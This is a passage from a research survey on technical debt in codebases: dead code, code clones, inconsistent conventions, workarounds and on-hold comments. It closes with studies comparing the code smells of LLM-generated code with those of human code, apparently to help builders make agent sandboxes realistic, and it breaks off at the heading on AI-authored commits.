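The two highest figures come from run-time logs, so a function counts as dead if nobody used it during the recording. But the PHP system's developers later deleted the 2,740 files, so they evidently agreed that the files were useless. The Google figure is the share of code that the project has already removed, and more dead code may well remain.

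The share of dead code varies at least as much between projects as between ways of measuring it. In 23 open-source Java desktop programs, the share of methods that were dead, averaged over each program's history, ranged from 0.5% in a calculator to 37%. A sandbox builder could aim for 2% or 12% and be within the normal range. None of these shares includes stale flags or commented-out blocks, because the researchers counted whole methods and files.

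In five years, Meta's SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines of code through over 370,000 change requests, or about 270 lines per request. It analyses hundreds of millions of lines, but these totals don't give the share of dead code at any moment because developers kept adding code throughout. According to *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025), over 14% of all changes at the company are explicitly for improving code, including large campaigns to delete dead code. Smaller teams also remove dead code. Dorfmeister (2026), in *Dead Code Shouldn't Exist*, describes removing 28,000 lines with Knip, a tool that finds unused code. A clean directory in a company project may therefore just have been cleaned up recently.

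### Why developers leave dead code in place

Romano and colleagues interviewed six software professionals about dead code. Some of what they described was deliberate. One developer had just adapted a program to a manufacturer's 2014 and 2015 televisions and had also written code for the 2016 models, which nothing would use until the following year. Others wrote methods for reading and changing every value in a class without checking whether anyone would need them.

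Other dead code comes from later changes. A developer changes the only function that calls another one and doesn't notice that the second function now has no callers, or does notice but keeps the unused function for a while just in case. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) describes the same process for whole features, which lose users as they age until the company switches them off, though their code can easily remain in the codebase. Web applications can also acquire dead code from third-party libraries. Malavolta, Nirghin and colleagues point out in *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* that developers who include a library also include the functions they don't use.

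Developers do not always delete the dead code they find. If they lack time or aren't sure it is dead, they may put a comment above it to warn others. If they are sure but think they might want it again, they may comment it out, even though version control would keep a copy. Project managers tell them to leave dead code alone in software taken over from another company. One interviewee explained that if a deletion introduces a bug, the customer can ask why anyone changed code that worked.

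Answers from six people in the researchers' own network can't show how often each of these things happens. They do suggest that dead code in real projects has several origins, and that only some of it is marked with a comment.

### Four types of code clone

Researchers usually divide code clones into four types, according to how closely the copy resembles the original. Suppose the original is the body of a Python function named `order_total`, which adds up the prices in an order:

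```python
total = 0
for item in items:
    total += item.price
return total
```

A type 1 clone is identical apart from spacing and comments:

```python
total = 0
for item in items:  # prices include tax
    total += item.price
return total
```

A type 2 clone also has different names or constant values, but the same structure:

```python
weight = 0
for box in boxes:
    weight += box.kilos
return weight
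```

In a type 3 clone, somebody has also added, removed or changed statements. Here the copy takes quantities into account:

```python
total = 0
for item in items:
    total += item.price * item.quantity
return total
```

A type 4 clone does the same job as the original with different code. This version adds the first price to the total of the rest, which it gets by calling the same function again:

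```python
if not items:
    return 0
first, *rest = items
return first.price + order_total(rest)
```

Type 4 clones may not involve copying, since two developers can solve the same problem independently. Tools that compare text or statements generally miss them, so the rates below mostly cover the other three types.

*Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017), a study that dates from 2009, shows how many decisions go into a clone detector. The researchers first replaced names and constants with neutral ones, so that types 1 and 2 looked the same. They called both of these exact clones and type 3 clones inconsistent. For Java and C#, a clone had to be at least ten statements long and stay within one method. Two inconsistent copies could differ by up to five insertions, deletions or changes, but by no more than 20% of the clone's length, so a ten-statement clone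 could have only two differences. None of the four examples would count under these rules, because they are all too short, and neither would the copied block in the invoice function at the start of this report.

### Duplication within a project

The usual measure of duplication is clone coverage, the share of a project's code that belongs to at least one clone. Teamscale's *Practical Guide to Code Clones (Part 1)* reports typical values of 5% to 15%, counting only clones of at least ten statements. Values below 5% are very rare, and some systems exceed 50%. Teamscale sells a clone detector, so it has an interest in finding clones, but academic estimates are similar. Kapser and Godfrey (2008), in *"Cloning considered harmful" considered harmful*, cite several studies suggesting that 10% to 15% of the code in many large systems is duplicated, and one that reports more than 50% in a system written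 in COBOL, an old business language.

*On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (2021) gives a much higher figure. It compared about 11 million Java methods above a minimum length and found that 64.6% had at least one clone in the data set. About a third of all the methods had clones only within their own project, and another third had clones in other projects.

The two results are closer than they look. Clone coverage measures how much code is duplicated, while the Java study counts methods, so a short method counts as much as a long one. Their minimum lengths and similarity rules also differ. Clone coverage is more practical for comparing a sandbox with real projects, because a builder can run the same detector on both. A clone coverage of 1% would be more unusual than 12% in a project of any size.

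### Copies across GitHub

Duplication across projects is far higher. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, excluding forks (users' copies of whole projects). Only 85 million of the files were distinct, so about 80% were duplicates of another file.

Lopes calculates in *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub* that comparing every file with every other one would take nearly 22 million years for the JavaScript files alone, at ten milliseconds per comparison. The researchers instead computed a short fingerprint (a hash) of each file and looked for matches to find identical files. They also counted how often each word and symbol occurred in each file and compared the counts to find similar files.

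The overall figure depends heavily on which languages are counted. *Analyzing Duplication in JavaScript* (2018) gives separate rates for three of the four languages, and the fourth can be calculated with the file totals from Lopes's slides.

| Language | Files | Share that are copies | Distinct files (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 73 million | 40% | 44 million |
| C and C++ | 62 million | About 73% (calculated) | 17 million |
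| Python | 33 million | 73% | 9 million |
| JavaScript | 262 million | 94% | 16 million |

JavaScript accounts for about 60% of all the files and has by far the highest rate of copies. Without it, the overall share of copies would fall from 80% to just under 60%. Most of the JavaScript copies exist because developers upload the third-party packages their project uses along with their own code, so the same popular packages appear in many projects.

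None of these figures is a suitable target for a sandbox. Most of the copies that Lopes and colleagues counted are in different projects. An agent working on one project can't tell that half a million others contain the same file, though it might notice whether the project includes any third-party code. The study is more useful as a warning to anyone who measures "typical" code on GitHub, since a random sample of files will contain the same popular packages repeatedly. Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, concludes that researchers need to select and filter projects explicitly before they infer anything from such data.

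### Do clones cause faults?

The usual objection to clones is that a developer may fix a bug in one copy and forget the others. Juergens and colleagues tested this on five systems already in use: three written in C# for the insurer Munich Re, a 17-year-old COBOL system at another insurer, and an open-source Java program. They found 1,427 groups of clones, 724 of which contained inconsistencies. Developers of each system reviewed the inconsistent groups (only a sample for the COBOL system) and said whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault.

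On average, 28% of the inconsistent groups had unintentional differences and 15% contained a fault. Of the 107 faults the developers confirmed, 17 could crash the program or lose data, 44 caused behaviour that users might notice, and 46 did neither. In a typical serious case, somebody had added a check for a missing value to one copy but not to the other.

The COBOL system had the fewest unintentional differences. Its developers copied code so often that they routinely searched for duplicates before changing anything. This suggests that clones do less harm when developers know about them. *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016) reached a similar conclusion about three Java systems at a German company. There, 17% of type 3 clones contained faults, but developers changed most of these clones together, and the overall link between clones and faults was weak.

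Kapser and Godfrey argue that cloning is often a reasonable decision. Their best-known example is in Linux, where developers who needed a driver for a new disk controller copied the driver for a similar one and adapted it. A shared driver would be shorter, but every change to it would have to work on old hardware that few people still have for testing. Banks also copy code, because a mistake in a shared component could affect every system that uses it. When Kapser and Godfrey classified the clones in the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet program, they judged that as many as 71% could have a positive effect on maintainability. A later paper, *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (Godfrey and Kapser, 2021), recommends judging each clone by the developer's intention, the likely risk and what has been done to limit it.

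In principle, both sides can be right. The 107 faulty groups are 7.5% of the clone groups that Juergens and colleagues found, so many of the others could be harmless or useful. Kapser and Godfrey inferred the developers' reasons from the code and decided for themselves which clones were good. Juergens and colleagues did ask the developers, but to show that inconsistent clones have more faults than other code, they compared them with a range from the literature instead of with the rest of the same systems. Their average of 48.1 faults per thousand lines falls inside that range, which is 0.1 to 50. The safer conclusion is that unintentional differences between copies are risky, since about half of them were faults.

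### What a later reader can see

The invented Python file below contains an unfinished migration, a copied function that somebody later edited in only one place, and a flag that nobody removed.

```python
 1  from old_mail import send_mail
 2  from mailer import Mailer
 3
 4  def refund_order(request):
 5      order = find_order(request["id"])
 6      if order is None:
 7          return error(404)
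 8      pay_back(order)
 9      Mailer().send(order.email, "Your refund is on its way")
10
11  def cancel_order(request):
12      order = find_order(request["id"])
13      pay_back(order)
14      send_mail(order.email, "Your refund is on its way")
15
16  def export_orders(request):
17      if flags.is_on("new_export"):
18          return export_v2(request)
19      return export_v1(request)
```

| History | Trace in the file | What a reader still can't tell |
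|---|---|---|
| The team began to replace its mail library and stopped. | Both libraries are in use (lines 9 and 14). | Whether anyone plans to finish |
| A developer copied `refund_order` to make `cancel_order`. Someone later added a check for missing orders to the original. | Apart from the mail library, the two functions differ only in the check (lines 6–7), and a customer who cancels gets a message about a refund. | Whether `cancel_order` needs the check, or its callers already make sure that the order exists |
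| The new export replaced the old one, but the flag stayed. | Both versions are still there (lines 17–19). | Whether the flag is ever off |

The reader can guess the order of events from details such as the refund message, but the guess may be wrong. Juergens and colleagues had to ask the developers which differences were intentional. They did not rely on version histories, partly because a developer can copy and change code in a single commit, which leaves no record of a version in which the two copies were identical.

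Developers sometimes record in a file where its code was copied from. The Linux driver for one Atari controller, `atari_NCR5380.c`, is a copy of `NCR5380.c`, and another developer copied the Atari file for Sun computers. Kapser and Godfrey note that developers who make such copies name the file they started from, so anyone can follow the chain. They also warn that copied drivers can become dead code when nobody supports the hardware any more.

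Two copies may also differ because of a bug fix. In the three Java systems in the 2016 study, every faulty type 2 clone became a type 3 clone when developers fixed it, because the fix made matching copies differ.

### When smells appear and where they gather

In *When and Why Your Code Starts to Smell Bad*, Tufano and colleagues (2017) studied the histories of 200 open-source projects and found that most code smells were there from the moment a developer created the file or class. About 80% of the smells stayed in the code, and only 9% of the rest disappeared because a developer deliberately restructured it. They tracked five smells, including overly complex classes, but not dead code or clones.

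However, dead code seems to follow the same pattern. Caivano and colleagues (2021) followed dead methods through the histories of 13 Java desktop programs, a set that later grew to the 23 mentioned above. On average, about 90% of a program's dead methods had been dead since their creation. This fits the interviews, in which developers described writing code for later use, though in most of the programs developers rarely went on to use it. In 12 of the 23 programs, the median dead method lasted ten commits or more, and in one it lasted 83. Most of these programs are modest in size. At a company that regularly retires whole products, as Meta does, a larger share of the dead code was probably once in use.

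Smells are also unevenly distributed. Palomba and colleagues (2018) checked more than 17,000 smells of 13 kinds by hand in 30 open-source projects, and found that smells related to long or complex code were especially widespread. Romano and colleagues cite a study by Scanniello that tested 13 software metrics as predictors of dead methods. The number of lines seemed to work best, and methods in larger classes were more likely to be dead. A sandbox with the same small amount of debt in every file would therefore not match a real project's distribution, even if its total did.

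## How inconsistent are real conventions, and what do workarounds look like?

Two files can do the same job in different styles even if neither contains dead or duplicated code. A coding convention is a way of writing code that a team follows although the programming language would accept another. These are some common ones in Python:

| Convention | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | `order_total` | `orderTotal` |
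| Error handling | Raise an exception if an order is missing | Return `None` |
| Logging | Python's built-in `logging` module | `loguru`, a third-party library |
| File layout | All tests in one folder | Each test next to the code it checks |
| Import style | `from shop.orders import find_order` | `from .orders import find_order` |

*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between laws, which a team states and enforces, and mores, which develop without anyone writing them down. An automatic formatter can enforce laws about spacing, but not a habit that nobody has turned into a rule. A project can therefore have consistent spacing and still use three different names for the same thing.

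For a convention with only a few options, consistency is easy to measure by counting. If 45 of a project's 50 files use the same import style, its imports are 90% consistent. Naming consistency is harder to measure because names have no fixed list of options.

### Learning a project's conventions from its code

Allamanis and colleagues built Naturalize, a tool that learns naming and formatting conventions from a project's own code. Its n-gram model estimates how likely each token (a word or symbol in the code) is, given the four tokens before it. To check a file, the researchers trained the model on all the other files in the project.

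When a developer asks about a name, Naturalize looks for other names that appear in similar contexts and tries each of them in the code. It gives every version *y* a score

*s*(*y*) = (1/*N*) · log *P*(*y*)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *P*(*y*) is the probability that the model assigns to them. Take an invented snippet of 20 tokens that is 1,000 times as likely with the name `results` as with `res`. The scores differ by log(1000)/20, or about 0.35 with natural logarithms. Naturalize suggests the new name only if this gap exceeds a threshold. It can also conclude that a rare name belongs in an unusual place, so it doesn't try to replace every name it hasn't seen before.

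Names in the ten popular Java projects that the researchers tested were often predictable. Naturalize recovered the original name 94% of the time when it had to make suggestions for half of the names it could handle. For spacing and line breaks, the figure was 98%. *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) describes other tools that learn conventions this way, including a formatter by Parr and Vinju.

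None of this gives the share of code that breaks a project's conventions. In the version of Naturalize that accepts or rejects whole changes, the user sets the threshold by choosing what share of acceptable methods the tool may wrongly reject. The researchers estimate that share from the project's own methods, which they assume follow its conventions. With a limit of 5%, the tool may reject up to 5% of the existing methods, however consistent the project is. At that setting, it caught only about 40% of the methods in which the researchers had deliberately changed one name or one piece of spacing, so a single odd name is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

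### How often developers break conventions

Allamanis and colleagues also read 169 code reviews from Microsoft and found comments about conventions in 38% of them, including comments about naming in 24% and about formatting in 9%. Only 4% of 1,000 commits from eight open-source projects had messages that mentioned a change to follow conventions. The researchers think developers fix most violations before or during review, so few reach the repository.

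That explanation is reasonable, but one figure comes from a company's reviews and the other from open-source commits. Developers also fix convention violations without mentioning it, so the 4% is a lower bound on corrections, and it can't include violations that nobody has corrected.

Some violations clearly survive. The researchers ran Naturalize on 30 methods from each of two mature projects, and two evaluators judged each suggested name. Both found the suggestion reasonable in half of the cases. The evaluators had co-written the paper, but developers with no stake in the tool accepted 14 of the 18 other suggestions that the researchers sent to five projects.

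The developers of JUnit, a testing framework, at first rejected a suggestion to rename a variable from `e` to `t`. One of them replied that "we should consistently use e". Researchers then showed them the places where JUnit already used `t`, and the developers changed those instead. They cared about their rule but hadn't noticed that their own code broke it.

### Does inconsistency follow age, author and module?

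If a team adopts a new logging library and leaves its old modules alone, the old library will mostly be in old files and the new one in new files. A generator that picks a library at random for each file will not produce this pattern, even if it uses both equally often. In the invented example below, each project has 40 files, 20 with the old library and 20 with the new one.

| Project | Files created before the switch | Files created after the switch |
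|---|---|---|
| Unfinished migration | 19 old library, 3 new | 1 old library, 17 new |
| Random mixing | 11 old library, 11 new | 9 old library, 9 new |

Someone who knows when a file was created can correctly guess which library it uses for 36 of the 40 files in the first project, but for only 20 in the second. The same test works for authors and modules. A developer who prefers to return `None` will probably do so throughout the module they wrote, and a team that maintains one directory may have its own habits.

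This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Allamanis and colleagues say that every programmer has a characteristic style and that changes to a codebase sometimes create new conventions or alter old ones. However, their experiments tested how predictable names are, not whether unusual names came from particular authors or periods. Tufano and colleagues found that most smells are present from a file's creation. This also fits, because files that keep their original smells might keep their original style too, but the five smells they tracked did not include mixed conventions.

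The JUnit case also shows that real inconsistency can be accidental, since nobody was moving the project from `e` to `t`, as far as the discussion reveals. A realistic project might therefore have large inconsistencies that follow its history and small ones with no obvious pattern. Researchers could check this fairly easily, since version control records the author and date of every line.

When a migration is half-finished, it makes sense to measure consistency within each module as well as across the whole project. Naturalize makes no suggestion if a codebase has no clear preference, and a project that uses two logging libraries equally would seem to have none, even though each module might be completely consistent.

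### Names and comments that mislead

An inconsistent name may still describe the code correctly, while a misleading one suggests that the code does something else. Arnaoudova and colleagues introduced the term "linguistic antipatterns" for such naming problems. *IDEAL* (2021), which presents a tool for finding these antipatterns, describes them as departures from well-established naming practices and a sign of poor names.

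*Method Names in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) gives examples of method names that don't match what the methods return, taken from notebooks (documents that combine code with text and results). `get_prediction` returns nothing, and `get_target` returns a list of words although its name suggests a single target. `play_separated_track` returns an array, which a reader wouldn't expect from a method that plays something. The researchers propose this last case as a new type of antipattern.

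A tool can find such names by comparing the verb or singular noun in the name with what the method returns. The examples show a sandbox builder what misleading names look like, but not how common they are in a typical project.

Comments can mislead in the same way if somebody changes the code but not the comment. Real projects have many comments that could become outdated like this. *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing* (2024) reports that Arafat and Riehle found an average comment density of 18.67% across 5,229 open-source projects. It also reports a finding by Fluri and colleagues that seems reassuring: in three Java systems, 97% of comment changes came in the same revision as the change to the corresponding code.

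But that percentage covers only the comments that developers changed, so many other comments could still be outdated. Suppose that 1,000 code changes each make one comment wrong, and developers correct 100 of those comments, 97 of them straight away. The figure would still be 97%, although 900 comments would contradict the code.

Comments in real code sometimes contradict the code. *CCISolver* (2025) describes a study by Wen and colleagues, the largest so far of how code and comments change together, which found cases of developers introducing contradictions and resolving them. An occasional wrong comment is therefore realistic, but this finding doesn't establish how often one should appear.

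### What makes developers use workarounds

A workaround is code that avoids a problem, often in someone else's software, without fixing its cause. In *How do Programmers Fix Bugs as Workarounds?*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues studied 200 bug reports that developers on 81 Apache projects had closed with the label "workaround". They read the reports and any related code changes to find out why the developers had not fixed the bugs themselves.

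| Where the problem was | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another project | 40% | Thrift would not build with version 2.4.0 of a library, so its developers required an older version. |
| The project itself | 38.5% | A Mesos test failed because a thread took too long to stop. A developer raised the time limit from 5 to 10 seconds. |
| The environment, such as the operating system or network | 23.5% | Another Mesos test failed because of a Linux file service, so the developers switched the service off. |

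(The shares add up to more than 100% because some reports belong in two categories.)

In the first category, the problem was either in a library that the project used (24% of all reports) or in a program that used the project (16%). More than half of the second category are wrong settings, which the developers often resolved by telling the user which setting to change. Such advice may leave no trace in the code. The sample also leaves out workarounds that developers added without filing a bug report, so it can't show how common workarounds are overall.

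When developers changed their own project, they mostly changed settings or build files rather than source code. A workaround might therefore appear to an agent as an old library version in a build file, with no explanation of why the project doesn't use a newer one.

Yan and colleagues did not identify deadlines as a cause. Maipradit and colleagues report that Potdar and Shihab also found no correlation between time pressure and the amount of admitted debt in their four projects. Neither result rules deadlines out, since a developer in a hurry may not record the reason for a shortcut. In *An empirical study on downstream workarounds for cross-project bugs*, Ding, Ma and colleagues cite earlier work by Murphy-Hill and colleagues that gives other reasons for choosing a workaround, such as avoiding risk, not wanting to break an interface, and not fully understanding the cause of the bug.

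### Four ways to avoid a library bug

Ding and colleagues examined 271 bugs that spread from one project to another in scientific Python software, and found 60 where the affected project had added a workaround. In 39 of these, the library could not handle a certain type of data or an unusual input. Four others involved code that worked in Python 2 but not in Python 3.

The workarounds were usually smaller than the library's fixes, with a median of 26 changed lines compared with 36. For 43 of the 51 bugs that the library's developers had fixed, the workaround also differed in design from the fix. Ding and colleagues identified four patterns, which cover 37 of the 60 workarounds.

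| Pattern | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Call a different function | 10 | NumPy's `array` function crashed on some systems, so ObsPy's developers used `frombuffer` from the same library. |
| Call the original function only where it works | 15 | With NumPy versions before 1.9, SciPy lets only one thread at a time use certain NumPy functions. |
| Change the input first | 9 | Pyhrf converts 1-bit images to 8-bit ones because a SciPy function crashes on the former. |
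| Correct the output afterwards | 3 | The pandas library wrongly turned dates into integers, so Clair turns them back into dates. |

Some developers explain the extra code in a comment. In SunPy, a developer commented that one call is for "bugged versions" of part of the Astropy library. In SymPy, a developer left a comment telling later developers to change or remove a limit if NumPy ever drops its own. The developer of a workaround in PyMKS wrote in the commit message that it should be removed once the next version of scikit-learn was out, so somebody who opened only the file might not know it was temporary.

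A workaround can still be needed after the underlying library is fixed. NumPy's developers had already fixed the threading problem, but SciPy still supported older versions of NumPy, so its developers decided they needed the workaround anyway. The workaround is conditional, so users with a newer NumPy can avoid the restriction.

In other cases, the library's maintainers may never hear about the defect because programmers ask for workarounds elsewhere. Lamothe and Shang (2020) point this out in *When APIs are Intentionally Bypassed*, which studied workaround requests on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The defect could then go unfixed indefinitely, and the workaround could stay in place.

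### Comments that wait for something

On-hold comments, such as the note about the PDF library in the invoice function at the start of this report, are a small part of admitted debt. Maipradit and colleagues found 293 among 5,529 debt comments from 15 projects, or 5.3%. At that rate, a sandbox with 20 debt comments would have about one. The share ranged from zero in Columba, an email program, to 11% in Apache Camel, which connects different software systems.

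The comments mostly describe work that developers have put off until a bug fix, a new version or a date. One in Gerrit, a code review tool, marks code for removal when another project "fixes its issue 745". One in another project gives 26 June 2013 as the date after which developers can remove its workaround. Many are less exact, such as a complaint that "this crap is required" because of a bug in the database library Hibernate. The researchers' classifier recognised 230 of the 293 comments, but could extract a specific condition from only 80 of them.

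A follow-up study, *Automated Identification of On-hold Self-admitted Technical Debt*, tracked on-hold comments that refer to a particular issue in a bug tracker. It found 133 in ten Java projects, and developers had removed 93 of them. The removed comments had a median lifetime of 42 days, much shorter than the 166-day average for TODOs in general, though the two figures come from different projects and a median isn't directly comparable to an average.

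Developers removed 54 of the 93 comments before the issue they referred to was resolved, and 30 afterwards. The other nine referred to issues that were still open or that nobody intended to fix. Developers apparently removed about half of the 30 on the day of the fix, but 13%, or roughly four comments, stayed for more than a year after it.

Of the 40 on-hold comments still in the code, 10 were out of date because developers had already fixed the issues the comments referred to. The sample is small, and such comments are rare, with only 40 in about 4.5 million lines of code. The search left out test files and on-hold comments that don't refer to an issue, so the total for all on-hold comments would be higher.

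Some of these removals probably did not fix the debt. In a sample of commits that removed debt comments of all kinds, Maipradit and colleagues found that 58% had left the debt unfixed.

### A workaround that outlived its bug report

Yan and colleagues describe the full history of a workaround in Apache Beam, a data-processing framework that can run on another framework, Flink. In January 2019, a developer reported that old classes could stay in memory when a Beam program restarted after a failure. Flink loaded the classes again at each restart, but Jackson, a JSON library, kept references to the old ones in a cache.

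Five days later, the developer concluded that Flink was responsible and that its developers should ultimately fix the problem. Beam's developers couldn't change Flink themselves, so they cleared the cache whenever the program closed:

```java
public void close() throws Exception {
    try {
        doFnInvoker.invokeTeardown();
    } finally {
        FlinkClassloading.deleteStaticCaches();
    }
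}
```

The call in the `finally` block runs even if the normal shutdown fails. According to a comment inside `deleteStaticCaches`, the method removes references to Flink's class loader. The comment also links to the Beam bug report, which was then closed as a workaround.

Flink had its own report about the problem. Its developers traced the cause to the way Java frees memory, which made the problem hard to fix. They later marked the report as resolved, but Yan and colleagues found no related change to Flink's code. The latest version of Beam that they checked still cleared the cache, now through a class named `Workarounds`. A developer who looked only at the Flink report's status might think the workaround was no longer needed, but the cause was apparently still there.

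Apache Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large amounts of data, had two comments that were out of date. One said that a method's return type would change once developers completed issue HADOOP-6223. They had already completed it and changed the type, but the comment remained. Researchers reported this as part of the follow-up study on on-hold debt, and Hadoop's developers agreed and accepted a patch to remove the comment.

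The other comment was a note that developers should mark a method as deprecated (still available, but not for new code) along with the package in issue HADOOP-1230. The method kept old programs working and stopped one part of Hadoop from depending directly on another. The issue had been closed for a long time, and the method still wasn't marked. The developers agreed that somebody should deal with it, but considered it a bigger subject and suggested opening another issue.

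## Does code written by language models carry the same debt?

Most of the debt described so far is in code that people wrote. Studies of generated code have found that language models also write plenty of code smells, in some comparisons more than people do, but often different ones. Researchers who worry that a generated sandbox is too clean assume that a model would leave out the debt found in human code, and these findings don't support that assumption in its simple form.

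In some of these studies, a model writes a single function from a short description, without seeing any project. In others, a coding agent changes an existing project, and developers decide what to keep. In many sandboxes, a model writes the whole project, so the findings may not carry over. A model writing a single function has no neighbouring code to duplicate, and an agent in an existing project can imitate the code people have already written there.

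### Single functions

In the largest comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions from open-source projects and had three models write each one again from its docstring (the comment that describes what a function does), usually along with its name and parameters. The generated versions are meant to do the same job as the original.

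| Language | Lines per function, human | Lines per function, generated | Complexity, human | Complexity, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Java | 14.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| C | 26.4 | 11.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

(Complexity here means cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without branches scores 1.)

The generated functions are about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think this is because the models leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. The prompts may be partly responsible, since the average docstring had only about 25 to 39 words and symbols, depending on the language. Developers may have added checks to a human function over years of bug reports that its docstring doesn't mention.

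Shorter functions aren't necessarily cleaner. Whether generated code is cleaner than human code depends on which model wrote it. In Python, the static analyser Pylint found at least one defect in 55% of the human functions, 39% of ChatGPT's, 61% of DeepSeek-Coder's and 62% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. The human code had about 12 defects per 100 lines, compared with about 10 for ChatGPT and 28 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

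The kinds of defect differ more consistently. The human functions had more of the problems that build up in old code that has been changed many times, while the generated ones had repetitive faults such as unused parameters. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also found more leftover debugging code in the generated functions. The human functions had more complicated control flow and more faulty exception handling.

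Neither version can show whether models write TODO comments, because the researchers switched off the rules about style and documentation. Most of the models are now old, and "ChatGPT" in the Python and Java comparison means GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues also tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and it produced defects in about two thirds of them. This shows that a recent model can still write flawed code, but the figure isn't comparable to the percentages above because they chose tasks that tend to cause problems.

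### Which human code to compare with

Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other on whether models write more smells than people. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) compared Java code from four models with reference solutions and found 63% more smells in the generated code. The increase ranged from 42% for Falcon to 85% for Codex, and was larger for more complex tasks. But the reference solutions came from textbooks and highly rated Stack Overflow answers. People write such code for others to learn from, so it is probably tidier than the code they write at work.

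*Clean Code, Better Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary code from GitHub instead. It ran the analyser SonarQube on about 450,000 human Python functions, and on 3,000 functions that three open models wrote from descriptions in the same data set. The paper gives only totals, but dividing these by the number of functions gives rates that can be compared.

| Smell | Human, per 1,000 functions | Generated, per 1,000 functions |
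|---|---|---|
| Name breaks a convention | 296 | 108 |
| Logic too hard to follow | 75 | 10 |
| Too many parameters | 29 | 11 |
| Commented-out code | 23 | None listed |
| Nested conditions that could be one | 19 | 12 |
| Empty block | 5 | 2 |
| Variable assigned to itself | 1 | 5 |
| Dead code | 1 | None listed |

By this count, human-written functions have about three times as many smells as generated ones. Length probably explains part of the difference. If the generated functions were half as long as the human ones here too, human code would have about 1.5 times as many smells per line.

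Commented-out code is the most interesting smell for a sandbox builder. At the human rate, 3,000 functions would contain about 70 blocks of it, but the table of smells in generated code has no row for it. This makes sense, because a model that writes a function once has no earlier version to comment out. The table also has no row for dead code, but that means little, since the human rate would give only about three cases. The three models, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and MagiCoder, are all several generations old, so somebody should repeat the count with current ones.

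The choice of human code also matters in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025), which compares solutions to introductory, interview and competition questions. The generated solutions had fewer smells than the human ones for most types of question. But for introductory questions, the odds of a smell were 3.57 times as high when the model had no examples to follow. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, also found both improvements and risks. The GitHub comparison is the most relevant of these because a sandbox is supposed to resemble an ordinary repository rather than a textbook or a competition entry.

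How many smells a model's code has also depends on its training. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removed most smells from the GitHub functions, then trained two models further on the cleaned data. After this training, the models wrote code with about 80% fewer smells. A sandbox builder usually doesn't know whether the developer of a commercial model did something similar.

In *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?*, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024) gave two small models existing Python code and measured the probability the models assigned to each token of a smelly passage, given the code before it. The average was above 50% for 10 of 13 smells, including handlers that catch every kind of exception. But Velasco and colleagues note that they haven't shown that a high average predicts smells in code that a model writes freely.

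### Names and phrasing

Smells are only one way in which generated code could differ from human code. Improta and colleagues also measured how predictable each author's code is, using n-gram models like the one in Naturalize. They express the result as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between at each point. If *H* is the average number of bits of surprise per token, then

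perplexity = 2^*H*

A model trained on human Python code had an *H* of 5.06 on other human Python code, which is a perplexity of about 33. A model trained and tested on ChatGPT's Python code had a perplexity of about 38, so ChatGPT's code was slightly less predictable to a model trained on the same kind of code. When the researchers trained models on generated Python and tested them on human Python, the perplexity rose to between 88 and 89. It was lower in the reverse case, when models trained on human code were tested on generated code. One explanation is that language models use a narrower range of people's coding habits.

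To see how much of this comes from names, the researchers replaced every name and constant with a placeholder and repeated the measurement within each author's code. Human code was then the least predictable in all three languages, at 0.95 bits per token in Python compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for the models. The researchers conclude that names account for most of the gap between human and model code, but that a smaller difference in structure remains.

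ChatGPT's function names were also longer, averaging 17.6 characters in Python compared with 13.7 for people, and 18.4 compared with 13.8 in Java. There was no such difference in C, which the researchers attributed to the descriptive names that C programmers already use. However, their C prompt told ChatGPT to use the exact signature provided, including the function's name, so the C results can't show which names it would have chosen.

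The researchers removed all comments before this analysis, so it doesn't show whether models comment more than people do. The analysis also relies on hundreds of thousands of functions, and a difference that is obvious at that scale may be very hard to see in one small project.

### Generated code that developers kept

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, found much smaller differences. They searched GitHub for comments that credit an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and worked out which function or file each comment referred to. This gave 42,792 functions and similar units, plus 9,843 whole files. For each, they looked for up to two pieces of human code written in the same repository before its first known use of AI. They compared the AI and human code on more than 50 measures and described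 the differences as rather small.

This contradiction is smaller than it seems. Mao and colleagues matched most of the human code to within 20% of the length of the generated code, which removes the difference in length that stands out in the function study. Improta and colleagues themselves found that complexity was a weak indicator of who wrote a function once they accounted for its size. Labeling errors could also hide differences, since 13 of 100 functions that Mao's group checked by hand were not clearly AI-generated.

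Developers also choose which generated code to keep, and often edit it. Mao's group suggests that careful use of AI explains the small differences. In a small survey by Xue and colleagues, ten experienced developers accepted 83% of the generated snippets without smells unchanged, but marked 77% of those with smells for rewriting. Sandbox code usually doesn't go through this selection and editing, so it is closer to raw model output.

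### Debt in AI-authored commits

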